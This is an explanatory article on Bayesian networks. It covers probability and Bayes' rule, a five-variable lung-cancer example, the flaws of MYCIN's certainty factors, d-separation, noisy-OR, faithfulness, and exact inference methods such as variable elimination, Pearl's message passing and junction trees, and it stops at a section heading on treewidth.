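# Bayesian networks in AI: how they reason and why their answers are hard to interpret

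## What a Bayesian network is and why AI researchers adopted it

A Bayesian network is a graph of variables joined by arrows, with tables of probabilities. A program uses it to compute how likely something is, given what someone has observed. For example, a doctor might enter an X-ray result to get the probability of lung cancer, or an engineer might enter readings from a gas turbine to get the probability of a particular fault. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, named the networks in the mid-1980s. Other authors call them belief networks, knowledge maps or probabilistic causal networks (Charniak, 1991).

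### Probability and Bayes' rule

A probability is a number between 0 (impossible) and 1 (certain), and the probabilities of all the values a variable can take add up to 1. If the probability that a randomly chosen person smokes is 0.30, the probability that they don't is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70.

A conditional probability, written P(A | B), is the probability of A among the cases where B holds. Suppose that in a town of 10,000 people, 2,700 smoke and live in clean air, and 81 of them have lung cancer. The probability of lung cancer given smoking and clean air is 81 / 2,700 = 0.03.

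Bayes' rule turns a conditional probability around. For a hypothesis H and some data D,

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D).

Here P(H) is the prior probability, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the data, and P(H | D) is the posterior probability, its probability afterwards. Suppose one of the 2,700 smokers in clean air, whose prior probability of lung cancer is 0.03, has a positive X-ray. If X-rays come back positive for 90% of people with lung cancer and 20% of people without it, the posterior probability of cancer is (0.90 × 0.03) / (0.90 × 0.03 + 0.20 × 0.97) = 0.12. The denominator adds the probabilities of the two ways of getting a positive X-ray, with cancer and without.

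The rule is useful because specialists usually know a conditional probability better in one direction than in the other. David Heckerman writes in *The Certainty-Factor Model* that physicians prefer to estimate how often a disease produces a symptom. That frequency is fairly stable, while the probability of the disease given the symptom changes with how common the disease and other possible causes of the symptom are in the patient's population.

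### The lung-cancer network

A well-known toy example has five variables. *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public* (Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín, 2025), a study that tested explanations of such networks on lay readers, prints it in full. Two variables, whether the patient smokes and whether air pollution is low or high, each have an arrow to a third, lung cancer. Lung cancer has arrows to the X-ray result and to breathlessness (dyspnoea in the original).

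A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing directly to it. Smoking and pollution are the parents of cancer, and cancer is the only parent of the X-ray result. The network is acyclic, which means that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. The arrows in this example run from cause to effect, although the mathematics does not require that.

Every variable also has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. Smoking and pollution have no parents, so their tables have only one row each.

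| Variable and value | Given | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Smoker: true | – | 0.30 |
| Pollution: low | – | 0.90 |
| Cancer: true | smoker, high pollution | 0.05 |
| Cancer: true | non-smoker, high pollution | 0.02 |
| Cancer: true | smoker, low pollution | 0.03 |
| Cancer: true | non-smoker, low pollution | 0.001 |
| X-ray: positive | cancer | 0.90 |
| X-ray: positive | no cancer | 0.20 |
| Breathlessness: true | cancer | 0.65 |
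| Breathlessness: true | no cancer | 0.30 |

Subtracting each probability from 1 gives the probability of the opposite value. The figures are illustrative, not medical estimates. Smoking multiplies the probability of cancer by thirty when pollution is low, from 0.001 to 0.03, but by only two and a half when pollution is high. A table with a line for each combination of parents can record that kind of interaction, which a single score for "smoking" could not.

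These ten numbers fix the probability of every possible patient. Pearl (1985), in *Bayesian Networks*, showed that multiplying the table entries together yields a complete and consistent probability model:

P(smoker, pollution, cancer, X-ray, breathlessness) = P(smoker) × P(pollution) × P(cancer | smoker, pollution) × P(X-ray | cancer) × P(breathlessness | cancer).

For a smoker in clean air who has cancer, a positive X-ray and breathlessness, the product is 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.03 × 0.90 × 0.65, or about 0.005. Without the graph, someone would have to supply a probability for each of the 32 combinations of the five two-valued variables. The network needs ten numbers, which is a modest reduction. With thirty such variables, though, the full table has more than a billion rows, while a network in which no variable has more than three parents needs at most 240 numbers.

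To use the network, a person enters findings, which are observed values such as a positive X-ray, and picks a target variable whose probability they want to know. A program then computes the target's posterior probability. Researchers call this computation inference.

### From expert systems to Pearl's networks

In the 1970s most AI researchers thought that using probability at all required the billion-row table. They were building expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by applying if-then rules collected in interviews. MYCIN, a Stanford program for diagnosing and treating meningitis and blood infections, was the best known in medicine. Edward Shortliffe, one of its creators, lists the objections of the time in his foreword to Heckerman's *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (1991). Experts could not easily supply so many conditional probabilities or keep them up to date, and exact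 calculation took too long. Researchers could shrink the problem by assuming that symptoms were independent given the disease, but that assumption was often false.

MYCIN's developers recall in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* that they first planned to attach ordinary probabilities to their rules. They used certainty factors instead, which are scores from −1 to 1 that measure how much a piece of evidence raises or lowers belief in a conclusion. The program combined these scores with simple formulas. When two rules with positive scores a and b supported the same conclusion, the combined score was a + b − ab. When one rule's conclusion fed into the next rule, the program multiplied the scores.

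Heckerman shows where this goes wrong with a story about a Mr Holmes, whose two neighbours phone to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. One call supports "alarm" with a score of 0.5, and the other, from a more reliable neighbour, with 0.9. Together they give 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.95. The rule from alarm to burglary has a score of 0.99, so burglary gets 0.94. Holmes then hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake, which could have set off the alarm. This should make burglary seem less likely. But the rule system treats the earthquake as further support for "alarm", and therefore for "burglary", so the score for burglary rises from 0.94 to 0.99.

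Adding a rule that counts an earthquake as evidence against burglary would not fix this. The rule would lower the suspicion of burglary even on a day when no neighbour had called, although the earthquake is then irrelevant to whether there was a burglary. To get every case right, the system would need a separate rule for each combination of observations.

Heckerman then draws the same story as a Bayesian network, with burglary and earthquake both parents of the alarm. His tables give burglary an initial probability of 0.0001. The two calls raise it to about 0.0016, and the newscast lowers it to about 0.0006. These probabilities can't be compared directly with the certainty factor of 0.94, which measures a change in belief. The important difference is that the newscast raised the certainty factor but lowered the probability. When the discovery of one cause makes another cause of the same effect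 less probable, it is called explaining away, and the network produces this result without any rule about earthquakes and burglars.

*Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (Heckerman, 1985) proved that the original definition of certainty factors was inconsistent with the formulas MYCIN used to combine them. Redefining the scores in terms of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a finding is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false, removes the inconsistency. But the formula for pooling evidence then assumes even more independence than the simple probabilistic programs whose assumptions had driven researchers away from probability.

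MYCIN's developers knew about several of these faults early on. In one early version, a single contrary rule with a score of 0.8 could lower a hypothesis from 0.999 to 0.199, so they changed the formulas. An internal memo of January 1976 described other limitations and proposed alternatives. The team kept certainty factors anyway, partly for lack of time but mostly because the program's treatment decisions were excellent. The case against the scores was instead that nobody could rely on the same formulas in the next domain, where several causes might compete to explain one effect.

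Pearl came to the problem from psychology. Nilsson, in *Questions and Answers*, traces the idea to a 1976 paper by David Rumelhart on how people read. Rumelhart argued that readers combine inference from the letters up to the meaning with inference from the expected meaning down to the letters. Probability theory allows reasoning in both directions, from cause to effect and back, which the certainty factors did not. Pearl also thought the textbook account of probability was psychologically backwards. He argued that people struggle to judge how likely many facts are to be true together, but can readily say whether one fact is relevant to another once a third is known. That suggested storing the judgements of relevance first, as a graph, and then adding small tables of numbers. Pearl later told Edge, an online magazine, that the aim was to model the disease or the oil field itself, whereas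 the rule-based systems had modelled the expert's procedure.

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, told Communications of the ACM that in 1985 the people who shared Pearl's outlook were outside the mainstream of AI. Heckerman credits earlier, independent versions of the representation to Sewall Wright in 1921, I. J. Good in 1961 and W. Rousseau in 1968. Pearl's additions included a way to tell from the graph which variables are independent, and algorithms that update probabilities by passing messages along the arrows. This work helped him win the 2011 Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

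Shortliffe wanted to see a large working system, not just theory. Heckerman's Pathfinder was such a system. It helped pathologists diagnose diseases from slides of lymph-node tissue, and covered more than 60 diseases and more than 100 findings. Heckerman had first assumed that the findings were independent given the disease. He and his expert could not draw a network without this assumption until he devised a method for building it up from comparisons between pairs of similar diseases. With this method, the graph took about 40 hours. A companion method cut the number of probabilities that the expert had to estimate from 75,000 to 14,000.

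An early test gave mixed evidence that proper probability improved the diagnoses. In *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, Heckerman ran 24 usable lymph-node cases through three ways of combining the same expert's probabilities. The expert rated the output of the simplest probabilistic method above that of a method closely related to certainty factors, though the difference was only weakly significant. When Heckerman scored the diagnoses by their consequences for the patient, the two methods tied, and each picked the reference diagnosis in 17 of the 24 cases. A third method, loosely inspired by a different theory of evidence, picked it in 12. All these results depend on one expert, who had also supplied the probabilities. Heckerman later compared the version of Pathfinder that assumed independence with the full network, and the network did better by enough that he judged the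 extra labour worthwhile. Shortliffe, who had helped to invent the certainty-factor scheme, was persuaded and went on to write *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* with Heckerman, which sets out the limits of certainty factors.

### Where people use them

Shortliffe's foreword already mentions engineering systems, built with Heckerman's methods, for repairing jet engines and finding out why power-station gas turbines lose efficiency. Researchers also continue to build Bayesian networks for medicine. *Construction of a Bayesian network-based risk prediction model for hepatocellular carcinoma*, published since mid-2025, presents a network that estimates the risk of liver cancer in patients with cirrhosis. It ranked a patient who had the cancer above one who did not about 86% of the time, against 78% for logistic regression, the standard statistical method. The two methods had nearly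 the same accuracy (0.940 and 0.934). *A Treatment Decision Model for Cutaneous Squamous Cell Carcinoma* presents another recent network, which helps choose between surgery and immunotherapy for skin cancer. Its developers checked it against 66 past cases. Both networks are research models, still some way from routine care.

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, not Bayesian networks. They learn from data by adjusting enormous numbers of internal weights, and no individual weight has a label that a person could read. In the lung-cancer network, by contrast, every variable has a name and every number is a probability that one can explain in plain English.

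The answers a Bayesian network gives are often hard to understand. Babakov and colleagues observe that non-experts find the reasoning of these networks hard to interpret. Nicoletti, Hahn and Stoelinga (2025), in *BayesL*, point out that even analysts still lack a unified way to query a network and verify what it implies. Lacave and Díez (2002), in *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks*, attribute the difficulty to the same feature that recommended the networks over MYCIN, which is that they follow the laws of probability. Doctors don't usually think that way, but they can follow a program that imitates an expert's rules, because it can list the rules it applied.

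Suppose a patient smokes, has a positive X-ray and is breathless. When a doctor enters these findings into the lung-cancer network, the posterior probability of cancer is 0.24, up from 0.012 before any findings. That is a twentyfold increase, but the patient still probably does not have cancer. The doctor can read all ten numbers used to calculate this result in under a minute, but 0.24 is not among them, and they don't show how much of the increase came from the X-ray and how much from the smoking.

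## How the graph records which variables depend on which

The lung-cancer network needs only ten numbers because it lacks several possible arrows. A modeler who leaves out an arrow is claiming that one variable is irrelevant to another, either outright or once certain other variables are known.

### Thirty-one numbers or ten

The chain rule of probability holds for any set of variables, with or without a graph. It builds up the probability of a complete case one variable at a time, conditioning each variable on all the earlier ones:

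P(smoker, pollution, cancer, X-ray, breathlessness) = P(smoker) × P(pollution | smoker) × P(cancer | smoker, pollution) × P(X-ray | smoker, pollution, cancer) × P(breathlessness | smoker, pollution, cancer, X-ray).

With two-valued variables, these five tables need 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 numbers, or 31 in total. The chain rule alone therefore saves no numbers over a single table of all 32 combinations, which also needs 31 because its entries add up to 1 and the last can be worked out from the rest.

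The saving comes from deleting conditions. As Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, explain, the crucial information is which variables do not appear among the direct influences on a given variable. Smoking has no arrow to pollution, so the second table shrinks from two numbers to one. Only cancer points to the X-ray result, so that table shrinks from eight numbers to two. The table for breathlessness shrinks from sixteen to two for the same reason. That leaves 1 + 1 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 10. For a network with variables x₁ to xₙ, the general formula is

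P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

This is the factorisation of the joint distribution, the joint distribution being the full list of probabilities for every combination of values.

Each deletion is an assumption about the world that can be false. If smokers tend to live in polluted cities, the network is wrong to treat smoking and pollution as independent, and choosing the ten numbers more carefully won't correct that error.

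These claims are instances of the Markov condition, under which a variable is independent of its non-descendants once its parents are known. A variable's descendants are the variables reachable from it by following arrows. The X-ray result has no descendants, and its only parent is cancer, so once a patient's cancer status is known, smoking, pollution and breathlessness are irrelevant to the X-ray result. Smoking has no parents, and its only non-descendant is pollution, so the two are independent before anyone knows anything about the patient.

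An expert can build a graph by making one judgement of this kind per variable. Geiger and Pearl (2013) describe the procedure in *On the Logic of Causal Models*, a paper that dates from 1988. The expert puts the variables in some order and, for each one, picks a smallest set of earlier variables that makes the other earlier ones irrelevant to it. The variables in that set become its parents. The resulting graph implies many independences that the expert never considered. Finding them requires looking at how variables connect along paths.

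### Chains, common causes and common effects

A path is any route through the graph from one variable to another, regardless of which way the arrows point. At each variable in the middle of a path, the arrows can meet in one of three ways.

Smoking → cancer → X-ray is a chain. In the model, 22.2% of smokers have a positive X-ray, against 20.2% of non-smokers. The gap is small because about 97% of smokers don't have cancer, and their X-rays are positive as often as those of non-smokers without cancer. Among patients with cancer, the figure is 90% for both smokers and non-smokers. A chain therefore passes information between its ends until the value of the middle variable is known. Knowing that value blocks the chain.

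In the path X-ray ← cancer → breathlessness, cancer is a common cause of the other two variables. A positive X-ray raises the probability of breathlessness from 30.4% to 31.8%, although neither causes the other. If the patient is known to have cancer, the probability of breathlessness is 65% whatever the X-ray shows. Knowing the middle variable blocks the path, as it does in a chain, so the two structures produce the same pattern of independence.

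A common effect works the other way round. In smoking → cancer ← pollution, the path is blocked to begin with: 30% of people smoke in clean air and 30% in polluted air. Learning that the patient has cancer opens it. The tables give these figures for a town of 100,000 people:

| Group | People | With lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers, high pollution | 3,000 | 150 |
| Non-smokers, high pollution | 7,000 | 140 |
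| Smokers, low pollution | 27,000 | 810 |
| Non-smokers, low pollution | 63,000 | 63 |

Of the 1,163 people with cancer, 960 smoke, so the probability that a cancer patient smokes is 960 / 1,163 = 82.5%. If the doctor then learns that the patient lives in heavily polluted air, only 290 of those people remain, 150 of whom smoke, so the probability falls to 150 / 290 = 51.7%. This pattern is called explaining away, and MYCIN's certainty factors got it wrong in the burglar alarm example.

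The probability that a patient smokes falls because polluted air can also cause cancer in non-smokers. In clean air, non-smokers almost never get cancer, so most patients are smokers (810 of 873, or 92.8%). In polluted air, non-smokers make up nearly half of the cases. Cancer is still evidence of smoking there, since 51.7% of patients smoke, compared with 30% of the general population.

Babakov and colleagues left this kind of reasoning out of their introduction for lay participants because they thought it might be too difficult for the general public.

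Evidence about the common effect opens the path even if nobody observes the effect itself. For example, a positive X-ray makes cancer more likely, and smoking and pollution are alternative explanations for the cancer, so learning that one is present makes the other less likely. This dependence is very weak here because most positive X-rays in this network are false alarms, which neither smoking nor pollution helps to explain. Given a positive X-ray, the probability of smoking is 32.06%, and learning that pollution is high lowers it to 32.00%.

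### The d-separation test

Pearl's test for independence, d-separation, combines the three patterns. The "d" stands for "directional". A set of known variables blocks a path if at least one of these conditions holds:

- the set includes a variable on the path that is the middle of a chain or a common cause;
- the path passes through a common effect, and the set includes neither that variable nor any of its descendants.

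If the set blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they must be independent given the set.

The only path between smoking and the X-ray result is smoking → cancer → X-ray, where cancer is the middle of a chain. With nothing known, the path is open. Learning whether the patient has cancer blocks it, but learning whether the patient is breathless does not, because breathlessness is not on the path. So smoking remains relevant to the X-ray in a breathless patient, but not in a patient with a cancer diagnosis.

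The only path between smoking and pollution runs through cancer, which is here a common effect. When no variables are known, the second condition holds and the path is blocked. If the doctor knows only the X-ray result, the condition fails because the X-ray is a descendant of cancer. The path is then open, and smoking and pollution may be dependent.

Larger graphs may have several paths to check between two variables. Geiger and Pearl use a graph in which variable 1 points to 2 and 3, both of these point to 4, and 4 points to 5. Variables 2 and 3 are separated when only 1 is known, because knowing 1 blocks the path through it, where it is a common cause, and the path through 4, a common effect, is already blocked. They are no longer separated when 5 is also known, because 5 is a descendant of 4 and knowing it opens the path through 4. An extra finding can therefore create a dependence as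 well as remove one.

The test uses no probabilities, yet no test based on the graph alone could do better. *d-Separation* (Geiger, Verma and Pearl, 2013), first published in 1989, shows that two variables the test separates are independent whatever numbers the tables contain, and that some choice of numbers makes any other pair dependent. The paper also gives an algorithm that finds every variable separated from a given one, in time proportional to the number of arrows.

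The same algorithm can find which tables affect the answer to a question. Geiger and colleagues add an imaginary parent to each variable to represent the numbers in its table, then test whether the findings separate that parent from the target variable. Suppose a doctor wants the probability of cancer given a positive X-ray and does not know whether the patient is breathless. Any path from the imaginary parent of breathlessness to cancer must pass through breathlessness, an unobserved common effect, so it is blocked. The two numbers in that table therefore cannot change the answer, and an expert would not have to estimate them if this were the only question.

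A variable's Markov blanket is the separating set made up of its parents, its children (the variables it points to) and its children's other parents. Once these are known, every other variable in the network is irrelevant to it. The blanket of the X-ray result is cancer alone, and the blanket of cancer is the whole of the rest of the network. The blanket of smoking contains cancer and, because of explaining away, also pollution, even though no arrow connects smoking and pollution. A doctor who knows that the patient has cancer can still learn something about smoking from the air quality. Once the doctor knows about both the cancer and the air quality, the X-ray and breathlessness provide no more information about smoking.

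### Many causes of one effect

Missing arrows help less when an effect has many causes. A fever with ten possible causes needs a table with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows, too many for an expert to estimate sensibly one by one. The noisy-OR formula fills in such a table from one number per cause.

Each cause i has a strength pᵢ, the probability that it produces the effect when no other cause is present. The formula assumes that each cause which is present succeeds or fails independently of the others. The effect is then absent only if all of them fail, so

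P(effect | the causes present) = 1 − the product of (1 − pᵢ) over those causes.

In the University of Edinburgh course *Informatics 2D*, Lascarides gives an example with three causes of fever: colds with a strength of 0.4, flu with 0.8 and malaria with 0.9. A patient with both a cold and flu avoids fever with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so the probability of fever is 0.88. With all three diseases, it is 0.988. Three numbers are enough to fill the table's eight rows, and with ten causes, ten numbers would fill all 1,024 rows.

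Real effects also have causes that nobody has listed. Model builders allow for these with a leak probability, the probability of the effect when all the listed causes are absent. It adds one number to the count and one factor, (1 − leak), to the product.

The cancer table comes close to this form. Its leak is 0.001, the risk for a non-smoker in clean air. From the leak and the two risks with one cause present, 0.03 and 0.02, the formula predicts a risk of 0.048 for a smoker in polluted air, compared with 0.05 in the table. With only two parents, the formula would save just one number out of four, but the saving grows with the number of parents.

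*Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks*, a 1994 paper by Pradhan, Provan and colleagues (2013), describes a medical network covering diseases of the liver and bile ducts, with 448 variables and 908 arrows. Many of the variables had four levels, from absent to severe, so the builders used a generalisation of noisy-OR called noisy-MAX, in which the effect takes the highest level that any of its causes produces. According to Koller, in *Independence of Causal Influence*, this reduced the numbers needed from 133,931,430 to 8,254. The builders converted many of the probabilities from ratings in an older knowledge base, leaving a little over 560 to assess.

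The price is an assumption about how causes combine, and that assumption also determines whether explaining away occurs. Henrion and Druzdzel (2013), in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, worked out the exact condition. Suppose two causes are independent beforehand and someone observes their effect. Learning that one cause is present makes the other less probable if and only if

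P(effect | both causes) × P(effect | neither) < P(effect | only the first) × P(effect | only the second).

For smoking and pollution, the left side is 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005 and the right side is 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.0006, so the condition holds. It holds for a noisy-OR in general. This is easy to see without a leak, because the effect never occurs when both causes are absent, so the left side is zero.

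But some effects require both causes. Henrion and Druzdzel give the example of flammable material and a source of ignition, which together cause a fire, which causes smoke. Someone who sees smoke and then finds flammable material has more reason to suspect a source of ignition. The arrows have the same arrangement as those from smoking and pollution to cancer, so a reader needs the table as well as the graph to tell whether finding one cause, after seeing the effect, makes the other more or less likely.

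### What a present arrow leaves open

An arrow allows one variable to depend directly on another but doesn't require it, so only the missing arrows represent independences. Someone could draw an arrow between every pair of variables in the lung-cancer network, always from earlier to later, and choose all 31 numbers so that every patient had the same probability as before. That graph would be correct, but it would show none of the independences.

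Builders usually avoid this by deleting any arrow that the probabilities don't require. Even then, two variables joined by an arrow may be independent when considered as a pair. Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020), in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, describe two fair coins and a third variable that, apart from random errors, is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Seeing only one coin leaves the third variable equally likely to be 0 or 1, but seeing both makes it predictable. The graph therefore needs an arrow from each coin to the third variable, even though that variable is independent of each coin taken separately.

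Cancelling paths can have the same result. Marx and colleagues recall an example that Hesslow gave in 1976. Contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis (blood clots) directly, but they also prevent pregnancy, which is itself a cause of thrombosis. Suppose the two effects are exactly equal in size. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) gives equations for this kind of case, which fit the example if X stands for the pills, Y for pregnancy and Z for thrombosis, all treated as numerical quantities:

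Y = αX + noise₁ and Z = βY − αβX + noise₂.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = β × noise₁ + noise₂. X has dropped out, so knowing whether a woman takes the pill doesn't help predict her risk of thrombosis. The d-separation test finds two open paths between them in the same graph, which is consistent with this result because an open path doesn't guarantee a dependence. Once we know whether the woman is pregnant, knowing whether she takes the pill does help predict her risk, because conditioning on pregnancy blocks the path through it and leaves the direct effect.

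A network is faithful to its graph if the only independences in its probabilities are those that d-separation finds. Any extra independence requires the numbers in the network's tables to satisfy an equation exactly. Smoking and pollution, for instance, would stay independent in cancer patients only if the two products in Henrion and Druzdzel's condition were equal. If someone drew the numbers at random, the chance of satisfying such an equation would be zero. Meek (2013) proved in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, a 1995 paper, that almost all networks of discrete variables are therefore faithful. Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2024), in *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?*, proved a related result for Bayesian networks in general, including those with continuous variables.

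These proofs are less reassuring than they seem, because the numbers in natural and engineered systems are not chosen at random. Boeken and colleagues themselves mention a thermostat that turns up the heating when someone opens a window, so that the room stays at the same temperature. Thermostats are designed to produce that cancellation, and living bodies regulate themselves in similar ways.

Near-cancellations are also common, even when the numbers are random. Olko, Gajewski and colleagues simulated networks in *Since Faithfulness Fails* (2025) and checked whether every dependence that the graph permitted was strong enough to detect. Among networks with six variables and few arrows, only about half had all these dependences above a correlation of 0.03, and only about a fifth had them all above 0.1. The usual statistical tests need roughly 4,000 cases to tell a correlation of 0.03 from zero.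 Such weak dependences are a serious obstacle to learning a graph from data. They also mean that an open path in a finished graph may carry almost no information, as with the change from 32.06% to 32.00% in the lung-cancer network.

Two variables can also be independent for some values of a third variable and not for others. Suppose polluted air were so harmful that smoking made no further difference, and smokers there had a cancer risk of 0.02, the same as non-smokers, instead of 0.05. Smoking and cancer would then be independent in polluted air, but smoking would still multiply the risk by thirty in clean air. The arrow from smoking to cancer would therefore remain, and the graph would look exactly as it does now.

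The 1996 paper *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks* (Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues, 2013) showed how to recover such independences from the tables. Its example is a variable with three two-valued parents, whose table has eight rows. When the first parent is true, the other two make no difference, so four of the rows contain the same number and the table needs only five numbers. The paper represents the table as a tree that branches on the first parent, then on the others only if the first is false.

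To test for independence in a particular context, they delete the arrows that have no effect in that context and run d-separation on the remaining graph. When pollution is high in the altered lung-cancer network, this removes the arrow from smoking to cancer. Smoking is then not connected to any other variable, so a doctor who knows that the air is polluted can ignore whether a patient smokes when judging the patient's risk of cancer.

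## How a probability is computed from the network

The d-separation test can show that a finding is irrelevant to a target variable. If the finding is relevant, the size of its effect has to be calculated from the network's probability tables. There are several ways to do this, and the exact methods all give the same answer, but they differ in how long they take and in the intermediate numbers they produce.

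### Adding up every case

The simplest method, enumeration, goes through every combination of values that fits the findings. Suppose the doctor knows only that a patient has a positive X-ray. Smoking, pollution and breathlessness are unknown, which gives eight combinations with cancer and eight without. For each one, the program multiplies the five table entries that apply. The eight products with cancer add up to 0.0105 and the eight without cancer to 0.1977. The posterior probability of cancer is the first sum divided by the total, 0.0105 / (0.0105 + 0.1977) = 0.0503. The X-ray has raised the probability of cancer from 1.16% to 5.03%.

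Pearl (1986) points out in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks* that each additional two-valued variable doubles the number of products. With 30 variables and one finding, the program would need to compute more than 500 million products to answer one question. The network would be impractical to use, even though it takes little space to store.

### Eliminating variables one at a time

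Much of that work is repetition. The program multiplies by the same 0.30 in every case where the person smokes, when it could add up the products of the other factors in those cases and multiply by 0.30 once. Peyrard, Cros and colleagues (2015), in *Exact or approximate inference in graphical models*, trace the efficient exact methods to the distributive law, ab + ac = a(b + c). The left side takes two multiplications and an addition, while the right side takes one of each.

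Variable elimination applies the rule systematically. Suppose the doctor wants to know whether the patient with the positive X-ray smokes. The quantity to compute, once for smokers and once for non-smokers, is

P(smoking status) × Σ P(positive X-ray | cancer status) × Σ P(pollution) × P(cancer status | smoking status, pollution),

where the left-hand Σ adds over cancer and no cancer, and the right-hand Σ over low and high pollution. Breathlessness has already gone. Nobody has observed it, and its two probabilities add up to 1 whether or not the patient has cancer, so it would only multiply everything by 1.

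The program next eliminates the pollution variable by averaging the risk of cancer over clean and polluted air, after which it no longer needs the pollution table. The averaged risk is 0.90 × 0.03 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.032 for smokers and 0.90 × 0.001 + 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.0029 for non-smokers.

It then sums out cancer. A smoker can have a positive X-ray with or without cancer, so the probability of a positive X-ray for a smoker is 0.032 × 0.90 + 0.968 × 0.20 = 0.2224. For a non-smoker it is 0.2020. Finally, it multiplies these by the prior probabilities of smoking and not smoking, and normalises the results by dividing each by their total so that they add up to 1.

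| Step | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Sum out pollution | 0.032 | 0.0029 |
| Sum out cancer | 0.2224 | 0.2020 |
| Multiply by the prior (0.30 or 0.70) | 0.0667 | 0.1414 |
| Normalise | 32.1% | 67.9% |

The positive X-ray raises the probability of smoking only from 30% to 32.1%. Computing this by elimination took 14 multiplications instead of the 64 that enumeration would have taken.

The same procedure works for any network. At each step, the program picks a variable, multiplies all the tables that include it, sums the product over its values, and puts the resulting table back with the others. *Bucket elimination* (Dechter, 2013), a paper from 1996, showed that many inference algorithms that looked unrelated are versions of this procedure. Taking the largest value at each step instead of the sum gives the most probable explanation, which is the most likely assignment of values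 to all the unobserved variables.

Findings make the computation easier. Once the X-ray is known to be positive, the program discards the table entries for a negative one and no longer treats the X-ray as a variable. Dechter recommends handling the observed variables first, because fixing a value can split a complicated network into simpler pieces.

Any order of elimination gives the right answer, but a bad order can require far more computation. For example, a disease might have twenty possible symptoms, each with its own imperfect test. If the program eliminates the symptoms first, every step leaves a table with two rows, one for disease and one for no disease. If it eliminates the disease first, it has to multiply all the tables that include the disease, and is left with a table of more than a million rows, one for each combination of the twenty symptoms.

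### Passing messages

Variable elimination answers one question at a time, so a doctor who also wants the probability of high pollution has to run it again. In *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines* (1982), Pearl described a method that updates the probabilities of all the variables together by passing short lists of numbers, called messages, between neighbours. His version covered trees in which no variable has more than one parent. In *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems*, Kim and Pearl extended it to effects with several causes, such as lung cancer. The method requires a single path between any two variables, as in the lung-cancer network.

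Each variable V combines evidence from two sides. Lucas, in *Pearl's Algorithm further Explained*, writes the rule as

P(V | findings) = α × π(V) × λ(V).

Here π(V) is the probability of V given the findings on its parents' side, λ(V) is the probability of the findings on its children's side given V, and α is the number that makes the results add up to 1.

For a patient who smokes, has a positive X-ray and is breathless, the parents of the cancer node give a probability of cancer of 0.032, the average risk for smokers. The X-ray node sends the message (0.90, 0.20), the probabilities of a positive result with and without cancer. The breathlessness node sends (0.65, 0.30), the corresponding probabilities for breathlessness. Multiplying gives 0.032 × 0.90 × 0.65 = 0.0187 for cancer and 0.968 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.0581 for no cancer. Normalising these products so that they sum to 1 gives a probability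 of cancer of 0.24.

The cancer node also sends a message to the pollution node. The message contains the probability of this smoker's X-ray result and breathlessness in clean air (0.0758) and in polluted air (0.0863). Multiplying these numbers by their priors, 0.90 and 0.10, and normalising raises the probability of high pollution from 10% to 11.2%.

Pearl saw that if evidence travelled both ways, the same evidence could be counted repeatedly. A higher probability of cancer makes a positive X-ray more likely, and if that counted as new support for cancer, the two probabilities would keep raising each other without any new finding. He avoided this by keeping evidence from the two directions separate. The message a node sends to a neighbour leaves out whatever came from that neighbour, so the probabilities settle after a single pass through the network.

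The computed probabilities are exact. Suermondt and Cooper (1991) state in *A Combination of Exact Algorithms for Inference on Bayesian Belief Networks* that computing them takes time proportional to the number of variables, as long as the number of parents, children and values per variable is limited.

Suppose that smoking also causes breathlessness directly. The extra arrow creates a loop from smoking to cancer to breathlessness and back to smoking, and messages could circulate around it. Pearl's remedy was to assume a value for a variable that breaks the loop, such as smoking, and run the method once for each value. The results are then averaged, each weighted by the probability of its assumed value given the findings. This takes two runs here, but would take 1,024 if breaking all the loops required fixing ten two-valued variables.

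### Junction trees

The junction tree algorithm deals with loops by grouping variables together. Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter published it in 1988. Suermondt and Cooper, who call it clique-tree propagation, describe how a program builds the tree:

1. It draws a line between any two parents of the same variable and removes the arrowheads from the graph. Researchers call this moralisation, because it "marries" the parents. In the lung-cancer network, it joins smoking to pollution.
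2. It triangulates the graph, which means adding lines until every loop of four or more variables has a shortcut across it. The lung-cancer network needs none.
3. It finds the cliques, the largest groups in which every variable has a line to every other. These are {smoking, pollution, cancer}, {cancer, X-ray} and {cancer, breathlessness}.
4. It connects the cliques in a tree, so that a variable which appears in two cliques also appears in every clique between them. Here the smoking clique can sit at the top with the other two below it.

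Each clique has a table with a row for every combination of its variables. When a doctor enters a positive X-ray, the program first collects evidence upwards, passing 0.90 for cancer and 0.20 for no cancer from the X-ray clique to the top clique. It multiplies these numbers into the top clique's eight rows, which then add up to 0.2081, the probability of a positive X-ray. The program divides each row by that total and distributes the result downwards to the other cliques.

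Every posterior probability can now be found by adding up rows in one of the cliques. The probability of cancer is 5.0%, smoking 32.1%, high pollution 10.6% and breathlessness 31.8%. If smoking also caused breathlessness, the third clique would become {smoking, cancer, breathlessness}. This clique would contain the whole loop formed by the new link, so the same two sweeps would still give exact answers.

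### Treewidth

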